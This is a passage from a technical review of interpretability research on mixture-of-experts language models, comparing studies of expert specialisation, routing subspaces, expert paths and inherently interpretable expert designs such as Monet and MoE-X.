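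On sentences written for it, the labelled expert usually ranked first or at least in the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The control result is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts, so the router would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time. The result on the matching sentences is stronger, because a random expert would reach the top eight in at most one case in eight. It shows that a label can predict when the router selects the expert and which words the expert promotes.

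This does not show that the expert was necessary in the sense used above, because nobody removed the expert. The ranking counts only the direct path from the expert's output to the final scores. It leaves out anything later layers do with that output, which is a serious omission for an expert in layer 4 of 16.

A further analysis was meant to show that the jobs are fine-grained without relying on labels written by a language model. It sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The score of an expert for role-playing games, for example, rose from 0.11 to 0.42. But merging clusters can never raise this kind of measure, so finer clusters would give higher scores to almost any expert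 that differs from the average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which level of detail describes an expert best.

### The case for many unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues argue that every expert has to handle several narrow categories of text, which they call micro-domains, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. Under the *domain specialisation hypothesis*, an expert's micro-domains are related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are. Under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, they are mostly unrelated, and the expert is polysemantic, as a neuron can be.

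They give two reasons to expect the second. One is that related topics tend to appear in the same text, so they would interfere with each other if stored in one expert. Unrelated topics rarely appear together, so one expert can hold a separate transformation for each and apply the one that suits the token. This agrees with the finding of Chaudhari and colleagues that experts reduce superposition, since a router that sends interfering features to different experts reduces the interference within each one. The features inside an expert could then be clean even if the expert as a whole has no single theme.

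The other reason is that load balancing on small batches splits up topics, as described above. It is unclear how much this matters in OLMoE. Its training batches held about four million tokens, which should cover many topics, so the effect would be strong only if the balance was computed over much smaller parts of a batch.

To test the hypotheses without choosing micro-domains by hand, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find them. SAEs are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are nonzero on any token. These features are usually easier to describe than neurons. The SAEs for OLMoE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token. Those for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that runs 4 of 32 experts in each layer, had 131,072.

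One study estimated how far removing each feature would lower an expert's score relative to the selection threshold, and kept the 20 features that best supported each expert's selection. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into a single cluster if it has one domain, and into about 16.6 clusters, which is 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰), if they are spread at random. On average, they fell into 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

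Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections, but far from having a single domain by this standard. The standard is strict, since a broad but coherent subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The figure for chance also assumes clusters of equal size. If the sizes were unequal, random features would occupy fewer clusters, and the experts would look closer to random. The method also assigns each feature to only one expert, so when several experts share a topic, each gets only some of the topic's features. This could make their lists look more mixed than their routing is.

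Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts were strongly specialized in one part, such as GitHub code. Most received tokens from each part roughly in proportion to its share of the whole collection, so they are not dedicated to any of these domains, though they could be dedicated to others that cut across them.

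RouterInterp, their method for describing experts, allows for an expert having several jobs. It takes the 45 features that best predict an expert's selection. For each feature, a language model receives passages where the feature is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. It then combines everything into one description, with separate clauses for separate patterns. The description of one gpt-oss-20b expert covers words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

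A judge model then used each description to predict whether the router had selected the expert. The test contained 15 passages with selected tokens for every 85 without, close to the real rate of selection. Lasy and colleagues ran the same test on labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method and on lists of the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert.

| Description of the expert | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE (F1) |
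|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "selected") | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Short label from peak contributions | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

On OLMoE, the short labels did worse than the token lists and barely better than no description at all. Nearly a fifth of the labels scored zero. These scores are not directly comparable to the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because their test used only peak passages, had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and accepted looser matches.

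RouterInterp's descriptions are much longer than a twelve-word label, but that explains only part of their advantage. On gpt-oss-20b, a language model that could write at length but saw selected passages that weren't grouped by feature scored only 0.417. Grouping the evidence by feature seems to reveal patterns that are harder to see when the passages are mixed together.

Even the best descriptions leave much unexplained. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the passages the judge accepted had never gone to the expert. Longer descriptions bring diminishing returns, as going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only about 0.03 to the score.

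The features predict routing better than any description written from them. A simple classifier given all 128 active features in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b reached an F1 of 0.73 on a per-token test, but only 0.185 when given one active feature per token. The router's decision evidently depends on many features at once, which makes it hard to capture in any short description, whether or not the features are related.

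### Experts for Java and for geometry

Zhuo and colleagues also used SAEs but applied them to the output of the layer, and they found experts that look much more coherent. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum, the activation of an SAE feature i, when it is not zero, is

fᵢ = wᵢ · (Σⱼ gⱼ uⱼ) + bᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

where gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, uⱼ is the expert's output, and wᵢ and bᵢ belong to the SAE. The feature's activation thus splits exactly into one term per expert plus a constant. Zhuo and colleagues kept the positive terms, converted them to shares, and averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They say that an expert *dominates* a feature if its average share is at least 20%.

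The analysis covered layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. Between 57% and 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and at least 85% had one or two. Uneven router weights don't fully explain this concentration. In layer 30, the largest of the eight router weights averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution from one expert to an active feature averaged 0.51 of the total.

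A language model then described up to 2,000 of the features that each expert in layer 30 dominates. For one expert, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% for other experts. The figures were similar for experts on front-end web development (78.6% against 3.5%), geometry (78.1% against 2.0%), and arithmetic and polynomials (59.1% against 6.7%). Zhuo and colleagues conclude that experts divide the work by subject, but that the subjects are narrower than "code" or "mathematics".

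These four experts are illustrations rather than a random sample, and the paper gives no such percentages for the other 124. It reports that most experts' descriptions concentrate on a few themes, which falls short of one job per expert. Expert 72 has two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical fitness, as the superposed hypothesis predicts. The detailed labels also come from only one layer of one model.

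Counting features can make an expert look narrower than it is in practice. A feature for one Android programming library counts as much as a feature for a common punctuation mark, even if the punctuation feature is active thousands of times as often. An expert could have mostly Java features even though most of the tokens it processes have nothing to do with Java. The method also leaves out features that no expert dominates, which make up 13.6% of the features in layer 30 and may be the ones that experts handle jointly.

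### Neurons, peaks and ordinary tokens

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things.

| Study | What it describes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues, probing | The best neurons for chosen concepts | Tokens routed to the expert |
| Herbst and colleagues, labelling | An expert's largest contributions | 40 peak passages per expert |
| Lasy and colleagues | The router's decision to select an expert | All tokens routed to the expert, large contribution or not |
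| Zhuo and colleagues | The output features an expert dominates | Each feature once, however rare |

The results on neurons are compatible with the other findings, because an expert can have one neuron that responds only to chemical suffixes and another that responds only to legal citations, yet have no overall theme. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do have a theme, because the router sends each expert only related tokens. They assume this about the router, and Lasy and colleagues' evidence goes against it.

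An expert's peak contributions can also suggest a different job from the tokens it usually receives. The clearest example is OLMoE's role-playing-game expert, whose label scored 0.82. The words it promotes at its peaks include "raid", "spell" and "Damage", but the tokens it receives are mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into". An OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight on average, or about 250,000 of the two million tokens in the labelling experiment, while its label is based on 40 peaks. Unless the router selects this expert extremely rarely, role-playing games can account for only a small part of what it does.

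There is still disagreement over how much of an expert's behaviour its label describes. Herbst and colleagues present the labels as the experts' functions, but the labels fail the test on ordinary tokens if they are meant to describe everything an expert does. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about studies that found experts for particular languages or for refusing harmful requests. Such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else.

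The two SAE studies are harder to reconcile because they examined different models at different points in the layer. Lasy and colleagues used features of the residual stream before the layer's attention block, while Zhuo and colleagues used features of what the experts add afterwards. An expert could receive many kinds of token and still output a narrow range of features. Lasy and colleagues similarly suggest, but did not test, that routers may group tokens by the transformation they need rather than by their meaning. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts may need to cover less. Running both methods on the same layer, and weighting each feature by how often it is active, would show how much of the difference is real.

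Whether an expert's label helps explain a single output depends on the token. When the expert's contribution is near its peak, a short label probably describes fairly well what it adds. On most other tokens, the router could have selected the expert for any of many reasons, and the label will often be wrong. The labels could still be useful if an expert's contribution peaks on the rare tokens where removing it does serious damage, but none of these studies tested this by removing labelled experts.

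## Whether the combination of selected experts can be read

An expert with several unrelated jobs may still help show what a model is doing with a token, if the experts selected in other layers narrow down the possibilities. Suppose one expert handles injuries and computer code, and an expert in the next layer handles injuries and brand names. A token sent to both probably has something to do with injuries, although neither expert alone would show this. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be easier to interpret than single experts, but they did not test the idea.

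Two other papers seem to disagree about whether the combination of selected experts can be read. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) concludes that the sequence of experts a token passes through has a describable meaning even when the individual experts do not. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that understanding routing is at least as hard as understanding the model's internal vectors, which is an unsolved problem.

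### The part of a vector that a router can read

Ye and colleagues begin by working out which part of a token's vector can affect its routing. Let h be the vector that reaches the router (the token's *hidden state*), and let R be the router's matrix, whose rows are the experts' vectors rᵢ. The scores are then s = Rh. Every h splits in exactly one way into

h = v + b

where v is a weighted sum of the rᵢ, and b is perpendicular to all of them. In the language of linear algebra, v lies in the row space of R. An expert's score is

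rᵢ · h = rᵢ · v + rᵢ · b = rᵢ · v

because the product of perpendicular vectors is zero. Nothing in b can change any score in that layer, so b cannot affect which experts run there.

For example, suppose two experts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and h is (2, 3, 7). Then v is (2, 3, 0), b is (0, 0, 7), and the scores are 2 and 5. Replacing the 7 with any other number doesn't change either score.

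The visible part v has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. That limit is 32 of 2,880 dimensions (about 1%) in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 (about 6%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The guarantee covers only one layer. The selected experts process b along with v, so b can influence routing in later layers. *RARE* (2026) uses the same split to change a model's behaviour without changing its routing. An edit that doesn't affect one router's scores can still shift the scores in later layers, so the method also removes the part of the change that would affect the router scores at those layers.

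Ye and colleagues trained probes on six mixture-of-experts models to predict a token's top-scoring expert from v or from b. The approximate accuracies were:

| Expert to predict | From v | From b |
|---|---|---|
| Top expert in the current layer | 99% | 67% |
| Top expert in the next layer | 35% | 65–75% |

b cannot affect the current choice, but it predicts that choice two-thirds of the time because it is correlated with v. Ye and colleagues take the lower row to mean that each layer's experts use the content of b to prepare what the next router will use. Their claim that v contains almost no information about the next choice is too strong, because v predicts it 35% of the time, while a uniformly random guess among a layer's 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1–3% of the time.

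In all six models, b also has at least 15 times as many dimensions as v, so it is unsurprising that b predicts the next choice better. A fairer test would compare v with a random part of the hidden state that has only as many dimensions as v.

Language, token identity and position in the text are mostly encoded in b, and in the middle layers v contains little information about them. This suggests that routing in those layers depends more on other information than on a token's surface form.

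### Paths through nine layers

If each layer's router sorts tokens coarsely and by a different property, the sequence of selections across layers could sort them finely. Ye and colleagues call this sequence an *expert path* and follow only the top-scoring expert in each layer. They plotted 500 paths of the colon token in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths separated visibly according to whether the colon marked a type in Python code, introduced a list, or stood between hours and minutes.

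Their larger study ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded each token's path through layers 8 to 16. These nine layers allow about 35 trillion (32⁹) paths. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings in different languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish *grasa* (fat). Ye and colleagues say thousands of groups are similarly coherent.

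To test whether this structure comes from v, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters in each layer, using v, b or the whole hidden state, and grouped the tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. They sampled 100 groups of each kind and used automatic scoring to discard the few that had no clear theme. Ten tokens drawn from a group included on average 4.3 distinct tokens when the clusters came from v, 1.1 for b, and 1.4 for the whole hidden state.

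At least 95% of the groups of every kind passed the automatic screening, so v does not produce noticeably more coherent groups than b. But groups based on b are mostly repetitions of one token, while those based on v bring different tokens together. It would be useful to know whether a random 32-dimensional part of the hidden state also groups different tokens, since discarding 99% of the dimensions might be enough to make tokens hard to tell apart.

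The test also used clusters as a stand-in for expert paths, so the figure of 4.3 does not describe the paths themselves. Only groups with at least ten tokens could supply a sample of ten, so the samples probably came from the larger groups.

### How many tokens share a path

Ye and colleagues do not report what share of the ten million tokens belonged to such groups. The share matters because a path can be interpreted by comparing its tokens only if more than one token takes it.

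The nearest available figures are for another model. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the top expert in each of the 24 layers of a small model with 16 experts per layer. Their 7.18 million tokens took 6,263,708 different paths. At least 74% of the tokens must have had a path to themselves, since that is the share if every shared path had only two tokens.

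There are about 10²⁹ possible paths, so seven million tokens could cover only a tiny fraction of them under any routing. Gu and colleagues describe this as clustering, but the entropy of the observed paths was 22.2 bits, close to the 22.8 bits the sample would have if no two tokens shared a path. The shared paths do look meaningful, with some used mainly for punctuation, people's names, or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained".

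A path through nine layers is much more likely to be shared than one through 24, so the proportion of tokens that are alone on their path is probably lower in gpt-oss-20b, but it could still be large. A reader trying to explain a particular token might often find no other token on its path.

Training can reduce the number of paths. Gu and colleagues built a version in which neighbouring layers share a router, and its tokens took 5.1 million paths. They also restricted one such model, early in training, to its 500 most common paths. Its average accuracy on eight tasks was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. A person could examine 500 paths individually, but this was a small model, and larger ones might lose accuracy under the same restriction.

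Combinations that cover more layers and more experts per layer also identify more than a token's function. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, show that the complete record of selected experts in gpt-oss-20b is usually enough to recover the text. Ye and colleagues' paths include only one of the four experts selected per layer and leave out the earliest and final layers, where they found that surface features affect routing more.

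### Forcing tokens onto a path

Tokens with similar meanings could share a path without the path having much effect on the output. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each concept, they took a few example tokens and found the expert that most often ranked first in each layer. They then raised that expert's score while the model generated text, and let the router choose the other seven experts as usual. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen experts.

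Forcing the model to use a path associated with a format changed the text it produced. When Athmaram and colleagues routed a colon from Python code along the path for clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%, while a random path gave 2%. Part of this effect sustains itself, because a digit in the text makes more digits likely. Forcing the path for only the first token raised the share to 21%, and forcing it for the first four raised it to 60%.

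Paths for topics had much weaker effects. Across 60 neutral English prompts, a path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability still only reached about 0.8%. Since the two languages' words share no tokens, the increase supports Ye and colleagues' claim that paths group tokens by meaning. In the corresponding test for money, the generated text contained no more money words than with a random path.

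Of nine concepts, religion and money had strong effects and law had a weak one. The other six (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time) did not consistently raise the probability of their own words. The path for nature raised the probability of religious words and lowered that of nature words.

The intervention is also stronger than normal routing, since it gave the chosen expert about 96% of the layer's total expert weight, whereas a top expert normally has about 42%. When the researchers set the religion expert's weight at 0.42 (about 0.55 after rescaling), religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as without any intervention, but the result on a second list of religious words was not statistically significant. The effect disappeared when the expert had an equal share of one-eighth. The forced path also combines the most common expert from each layer, and perhaps no real token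 follows it exactly.

These results give paths some causal meaning, though less than the groups of related words suggest. The results also vary between models. The religion path had an effect in Qwen1.5-MoE but none in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where several concepts led to the same path.

### Why similar vectors get similar scores

Wang and colleagues also rely on the router's scores being linear in the hidden state, and use this to prove a limit on how far apart two tokens' scores can be. Let Π be the projection onto the directions in which the model's hidden states vary most. For any two hidden states h₁ and h₂,

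‖Rh₁ − Rh₂‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. On the right, ‖RΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions, and the last term covers all the other directions. The proof splits h₁ − h₂ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality. If the last term is small, hidden states that are close along the main directions must also have scores that are close.

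Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens in five models. As expected, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, and tokens with very different hidden states sometimes did too.

They describe similarity between hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similarity in expert use. Their own data show that it is not strictly necessary. Two hidden states with the same v have identical scores, however far apart their values of b are.

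Similar scores don't always lead to the same experts either, because selection is all or nothing. A tiny change in the scores can swap the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth. When Wang and colleagues kept only the main 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The top-expert paths that Ye and colleagues follow are therefore more stable than the full combinations, which depend on many minor directions.

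### What load balancing makes a router ignore

Load balancing also affects which directions a router responds to. Wang and colleagues model each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and the individual parts ξ average out to zero. When scores are small, the softmax gives expert i a probability of approximately

1/N + (sᵢ − s̄)/N

where N is the number of experts and s̄ is their average score. Averaged over all tokens, the ξ terms cancel, which leaves

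1/N + (rᵢ · μ − m)/N

where m is the average of rᵢ · μ over the experts. Perfect balance requires an average probability of 1/N for every expert, so rᵢ · μ has to be the same for all of them. The shared direction then raises or lowers all the scores together and has no effect on which experts win.

In practice, the router is also trained to help predict text, so this pressure should weaken its response to μ without removing it. This seems to happen in gpt-oss-20b. Its hidden states become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not, because the router responds only weakly to the direction the tokens share.

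Wang and colleagues found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without a loss term. But its developers also used a different optimizer, and its hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The comparison therefore cannot show that the loss term caused the difference.

This result may help explain why balancing on small batches weakens specialisation by topic. When batches are small, the shared directions vary from batch to batch, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this variation keeps the router from settling on the directions that distinguish topics.

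### Texts whose routing defies expectation

Having explained routing mathematically, Wang and colleagues report three results that are hard to interpret.

One study took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution and layer, it found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. It then measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. The sets overlapped by about 60% when different models had written solutions to the same question, and by roughly the same amount when one model had written solutions to different questions. The overlap was considerably higher when one model had answered the same question repeatedly.

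The 60% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets, because two random sets that each contain three-quarters of a layer's experts would also overlap by about 60%. The comparison between conditions is more informative. It suggests that the writer's style and method affect routing about as much as the question does, which is surprising only if one expects experts to specialise in particular problems. All the questions were mathematical, so changing the question did not change the subject much.

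The routing of a prompt also did not predict the routing of the response. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of similar prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The two prompts in each pair used nearly the same experts. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Analyzing the prompt alone can therefore miss much of what matters, but this does not prevent reading the routing of the response once the model has written it.

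When processing prompts, the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but substantially on the model's responses.

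Their explanation is that these layers mostly prepare the next output, and gpt-oss-20b begins its responses in much the same way whatever the prompt. Removing the special formatting around the prompt reduced the similarity, which fits the explanation. But ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B did not show a comparable collapse, and *DBES* (2026) reports that in some other reasoning models the deepest layers become more specific to a subject.

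### Counts for a text and paths for a token

These results conflict with Ye and colleagues' less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues mostly compare how often whole texts use each expert in each layer. Such counts omit which token went to which expert, and which selections in different layers were made for the same token.

For example, take a model with experts A and B in one layer and C and D in the next. In one text, half the tokens go through A and then C, and half go through B and then D. In another, half go through A and then D, and half go through B and then C. Each expert processes half the tokens in both texts, so the counts are identical, but the texts have no path in common. Similar counts therefore do not show that individual tokens in two texts take similar paths.

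Paths can have meaning even when the counts differ. If a path groups tokens by function, two solutions to one problem will use different experts whenever one has more equations and the other more prose. The collapse in gpt-oss-20b also occurs in the last few of its 24 layers, well beyond the nine layers in the path study.

The papers' findings on single tokens partly agree. Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b routed the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in the first layer in everyday and programming contexts, but to increasingly different ones in later layers. Ye and colleagues also found that colons take different paths through the experts in different contexts.

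Researchers still disagree about how much of a text's routing has a simple description. Ye and colleagues' examples show that some paths do, and Wang and colleagues' results show that one cannot infer from a text's subject which experts it uses. Applying the path method to the 60 models' solutions would help settle this by showing whether tokens with the same role in different solutions take the same paths.

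### Whether routing is as hard to read as hidden states

Wang and colleagues' general conclusion does not follow from their bound. The bound concerns how hidden states determine routing, and someone who fully understood the hidden states and knew R could also explain the routing. In that sense, routing is at most as hard to understand as the hidden states. It would be at least as hard only if understanding the routing were enough to understand the hidden states. But a router's output does not depend on b, which contains about 99% of the dimensions in gpt-oss-20b.

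They add that routing may be even harder to understand, since different hidden states can lead to the same experts. But this could equally make routing easier to understand, because "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents can share a path only if the differences between their hidden states don't change which experts are selected.

The evidence better supports a more practical version of the conclusion, that methods which describe routing through features of hidden states inherit the difficulty of reading those states. The most accurate descriptions of routing so far, by Lasy and colleagues, use such features, and their quality depends on how well the sparse autoencoder captures the hidden states. Among the five layers of gpt-oss-20b they tested, the autoencoder reconstructed layer 16 worst, and its features also predicted routing worst there.

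Grouping tokens by path avoids this dependence, because it needs only the list of selected experts and the text. But it works only for tokens that share a path with others, and someone still has to work out what the tokens in each group have in common.

### Tracing a selection to earlier layers

Another way to explain a selection is to ask which earlier parts of the model caused it. The residual stream is a sum, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split each expert's score into contributions from the token's starting vector t, the earlier attention outputs a and the earlier mixture-of-experts outputs m:

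rᵢ · h = rᵢ · t + Σ rᵢ · a + Σ rᵢ · m

Before the stream reaches the router, a normalisation step divides it by a number that depends on the whole stream. Li and colleagues divide every part by that same number, so the contributions add up exactly. If one part were actually missing, the number would change, and so would all the other contributions.

They measure a part's influence by how much its contribution varies across the experts in a layer. A part that adds the same amount to every expert's score has no influence, for the same reason that the shared direction μ has none after load balancing.

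In OLMoE, a token's starting vector strongly affects routing in the first two layers, then its influence falls quickly. In most later layers of the four models studied, the outputs of earlier experts affect routing more than the outputs of attention do. This fits Ye and colleagues' proposal that experts prepare the input to later routers.

A few experts have unusually lasting influence. In OLMoE, the strongest examples are expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 (both numbered from zero). Li and colleagues found that removing expert 9's contribution to the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15 changed the ranking of the top experts much more than removing the contribution of any other expert in layer 1.

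When they set expert 9's output to zero, the strong influence of layer 4 also disappeared. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14, and that the two together shape routing from layer 5 onwards. The steps of a path are therefore not independent clues to a token's meaning. If one expert usually activates another, seeing the second adds little information.

Tracing a selection to an earlier expert also doesn't show what that expert does. Tracing explains more when it leads to a part of the model with a known function. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Li and colleagues identified attention heads in OLMoE that help it to predict "Mary". These heads tended to influence routing in the last layer more than heads with no clear role in the task. One can then say that an expert's score rose partly because a particular head had copied information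 about a name, which explains the selection more specifically than a label for the expert would.

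## Experts designed to be small and single-purpose

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts lack a single theme because text contains far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts. If they are right, one remedy is to give the layer many more experts or to restrict what each one can do. Toy models provide some support for this, since Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in them as the number of experts grew.

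### Many experts from shared halves

The main obstacle to adding experts is storage. In an ordinary layer, the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of experts, so even a million single-neuron experts would need 4.3 billion weights in one layer of a model with 2,048-dimensional vectors. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by assembling experts from interchangeable halves.

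Like any feed-forward network, an expert has an input matrix and an output matrix. A Monet layer stores 512 input matrices Uᵢ and 512 output matrices Vⱼ, and any Uᵢ can combine with any Vⱼ:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x)

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and the formula omits some added constants. Each layer has 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters, each matrix holds 16 × 2,048 weights, so a layer's experts need about 34 million weights. Separate experts of the same size would need 17 billion. Storage grows with the square root of the number of experts, so four times as many experts need only twice the storage.

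The router scores the input matrices and the output matrices separately, and the weight of expert Eᵢⱼ is the product of its two scores. This saves computation, but the router can't select each expert independently. If it selects input matrices 1 and 2 and output matrices 3 and 4, all four combinations contribute, even if only E₁₃ and E₂₄ suit the token. The router has several heads that make separate selections, which reduces this restriction but doesn't remove it.

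Monet's published code also computes the neurons of every input matrix on every token, then multiplies the unselected ones by zero. Its router therefore shows which weights can contribute but, unlike an ordinary router, not which weights are executed.

Some of Monet's experts look very specific. One responds to chemical formulas and another to the names of US states. Park and colleagues cite two experts that respond to "Bay", one in place names and one in "Bayesian", as evidence that the experts separate different meanings. But seven of the ten strongest examples for the place-name expert are the word "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so the label "Bay Areas" describes it poorly. The paper doesn't measure how often such labels are right.

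### Removing a subject by switching off its experts

The main evidence for Monet comes from switching experts off. Park and colleagues sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router gave it at least twice as much weight there as in any other subject. They then switched off all the experts assigned to one subject and repeated the test.

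Accuracy on the targeted subject fell by 2.7 points on average, with drops ranging from 0.4 for a miscellaneous group to 5.5 for chemistry. No other subject lost more than 2.4 points, and most changed by less than one. The effect is selective but small. The model had answered only about 35% of the questions correctly before, compared with 25% for guessing, so an average loss of 2.7 points probably left most of what it knew about each subject. Some results also rest on few questions. The 4.1-point drop in engineering, for example, was six questions out of 145.

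The results for programming languages are much clearer. When Park and colleagues switched off the Python experts in a Monet model trained on code, the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the share for five other languages fell by 1.1 points on average. They switched off three times as many experts for JavaScript, but the share of JavaScript problems solved fell by only 9.1 points.

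They also switched off the 4.1% of experts whose selection correlated most with toxic output. Before this, the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 93% of prompts likely to elicit toxic text. Afterward, it did so for 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks.

These experiments show that large groups of experts divide up subjects, but they provide little evidence about single experts. On average, each subject had about 5,900 of the 262,144 experts in each layer, and about two-thirds of all experts did not meet the criterion for any subject. Switching off one expert also doesn't delete any weights. Each matrix belongs to 512 experts, so switching one off blocks a single combination and leaves both halves available to the others.

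### Sparse activity inside the experts

A different approach is to make the neurons inside each expert more selective. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, begin by rewriting the layer. If zⱼ is the list of neuron values in expert j, and gⱼ is the expert's weight, the output is

Σⱼ gⱼ Vⱼ zⱼ = V z

where V consists of all the output matrices side by side, and z lists the values gⱼzⱼ for every expert, with zeros for the unselected ones. A mixture layer is therefore equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are off. With two of eight experts selected and 2,048 neurons in each, at most 4,096 of 16,384 neurons are nonzero. Width gives the model room to store features separately, and sparse activity reduces interference between them.

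Within the selected experts, however, nearly all neurons are usually active. MoE-X, designed by Yang and colleagues, uses ReLU in its experts, which reduced the average number of nonzero neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

MoE-X also has a router that favours experts with few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the count. It treats an expert's input weights as random draws from normal distributions. The input to each neuron is then also normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s that depend on the token. The expected number of active neurons is

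D · Φ(μ/s)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(μ/s) is the probability that such an input is positive. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with μ = 0 should have 1,024 active, and one with μ = −s should have about 325. The router would select the expert with 325. This gives every selection an explicit reason, but the reason is that the expert will use few neurons, which does not reveal what the token is about.

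Yang and colleagues tested the design on models that predict moves in chess records, because the state of the board is known exactly. *Coverage* is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each fact about the board, averaged over the facts. *Reconstruction* measures how well the neurons together recover the board. The models had almost the same prediction loss.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
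|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary mixture provides nearly all of the gain in coverage. Some of that gain may come from having four times as many neurons to pick the best from, a problem that also affects the probing results of Herbst and colleagues. Most of the gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which raised the score to 0.829 without the special router. The router added only 0.011, and without ReLU it lowered coverage to 0.404. ReLU alone is not enough, since it lowered both scores in the dense model.

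Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because its experts' weights depend on each other, as described above. The scores cast doubt on the claim that Monet's individual experts are monosemantic. They do not contradict the results from switching off thousands of experts at once, because this test looked for facts about chess in individual units of one layer.

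Yang and colleagues also trained language models about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A language model described 1,000 randomly chosen units in one layer, then used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions were about as accurate for the small MoE-X as for a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and its predictions for the medium MoE-X were more accurate than for the autoencoder.

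### One direction in and one direction out

The smallest possible expert is a pair of vectors. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, use experts of the form

Eᵢ(x) = SiLU(aᵢ · x) bᵢ

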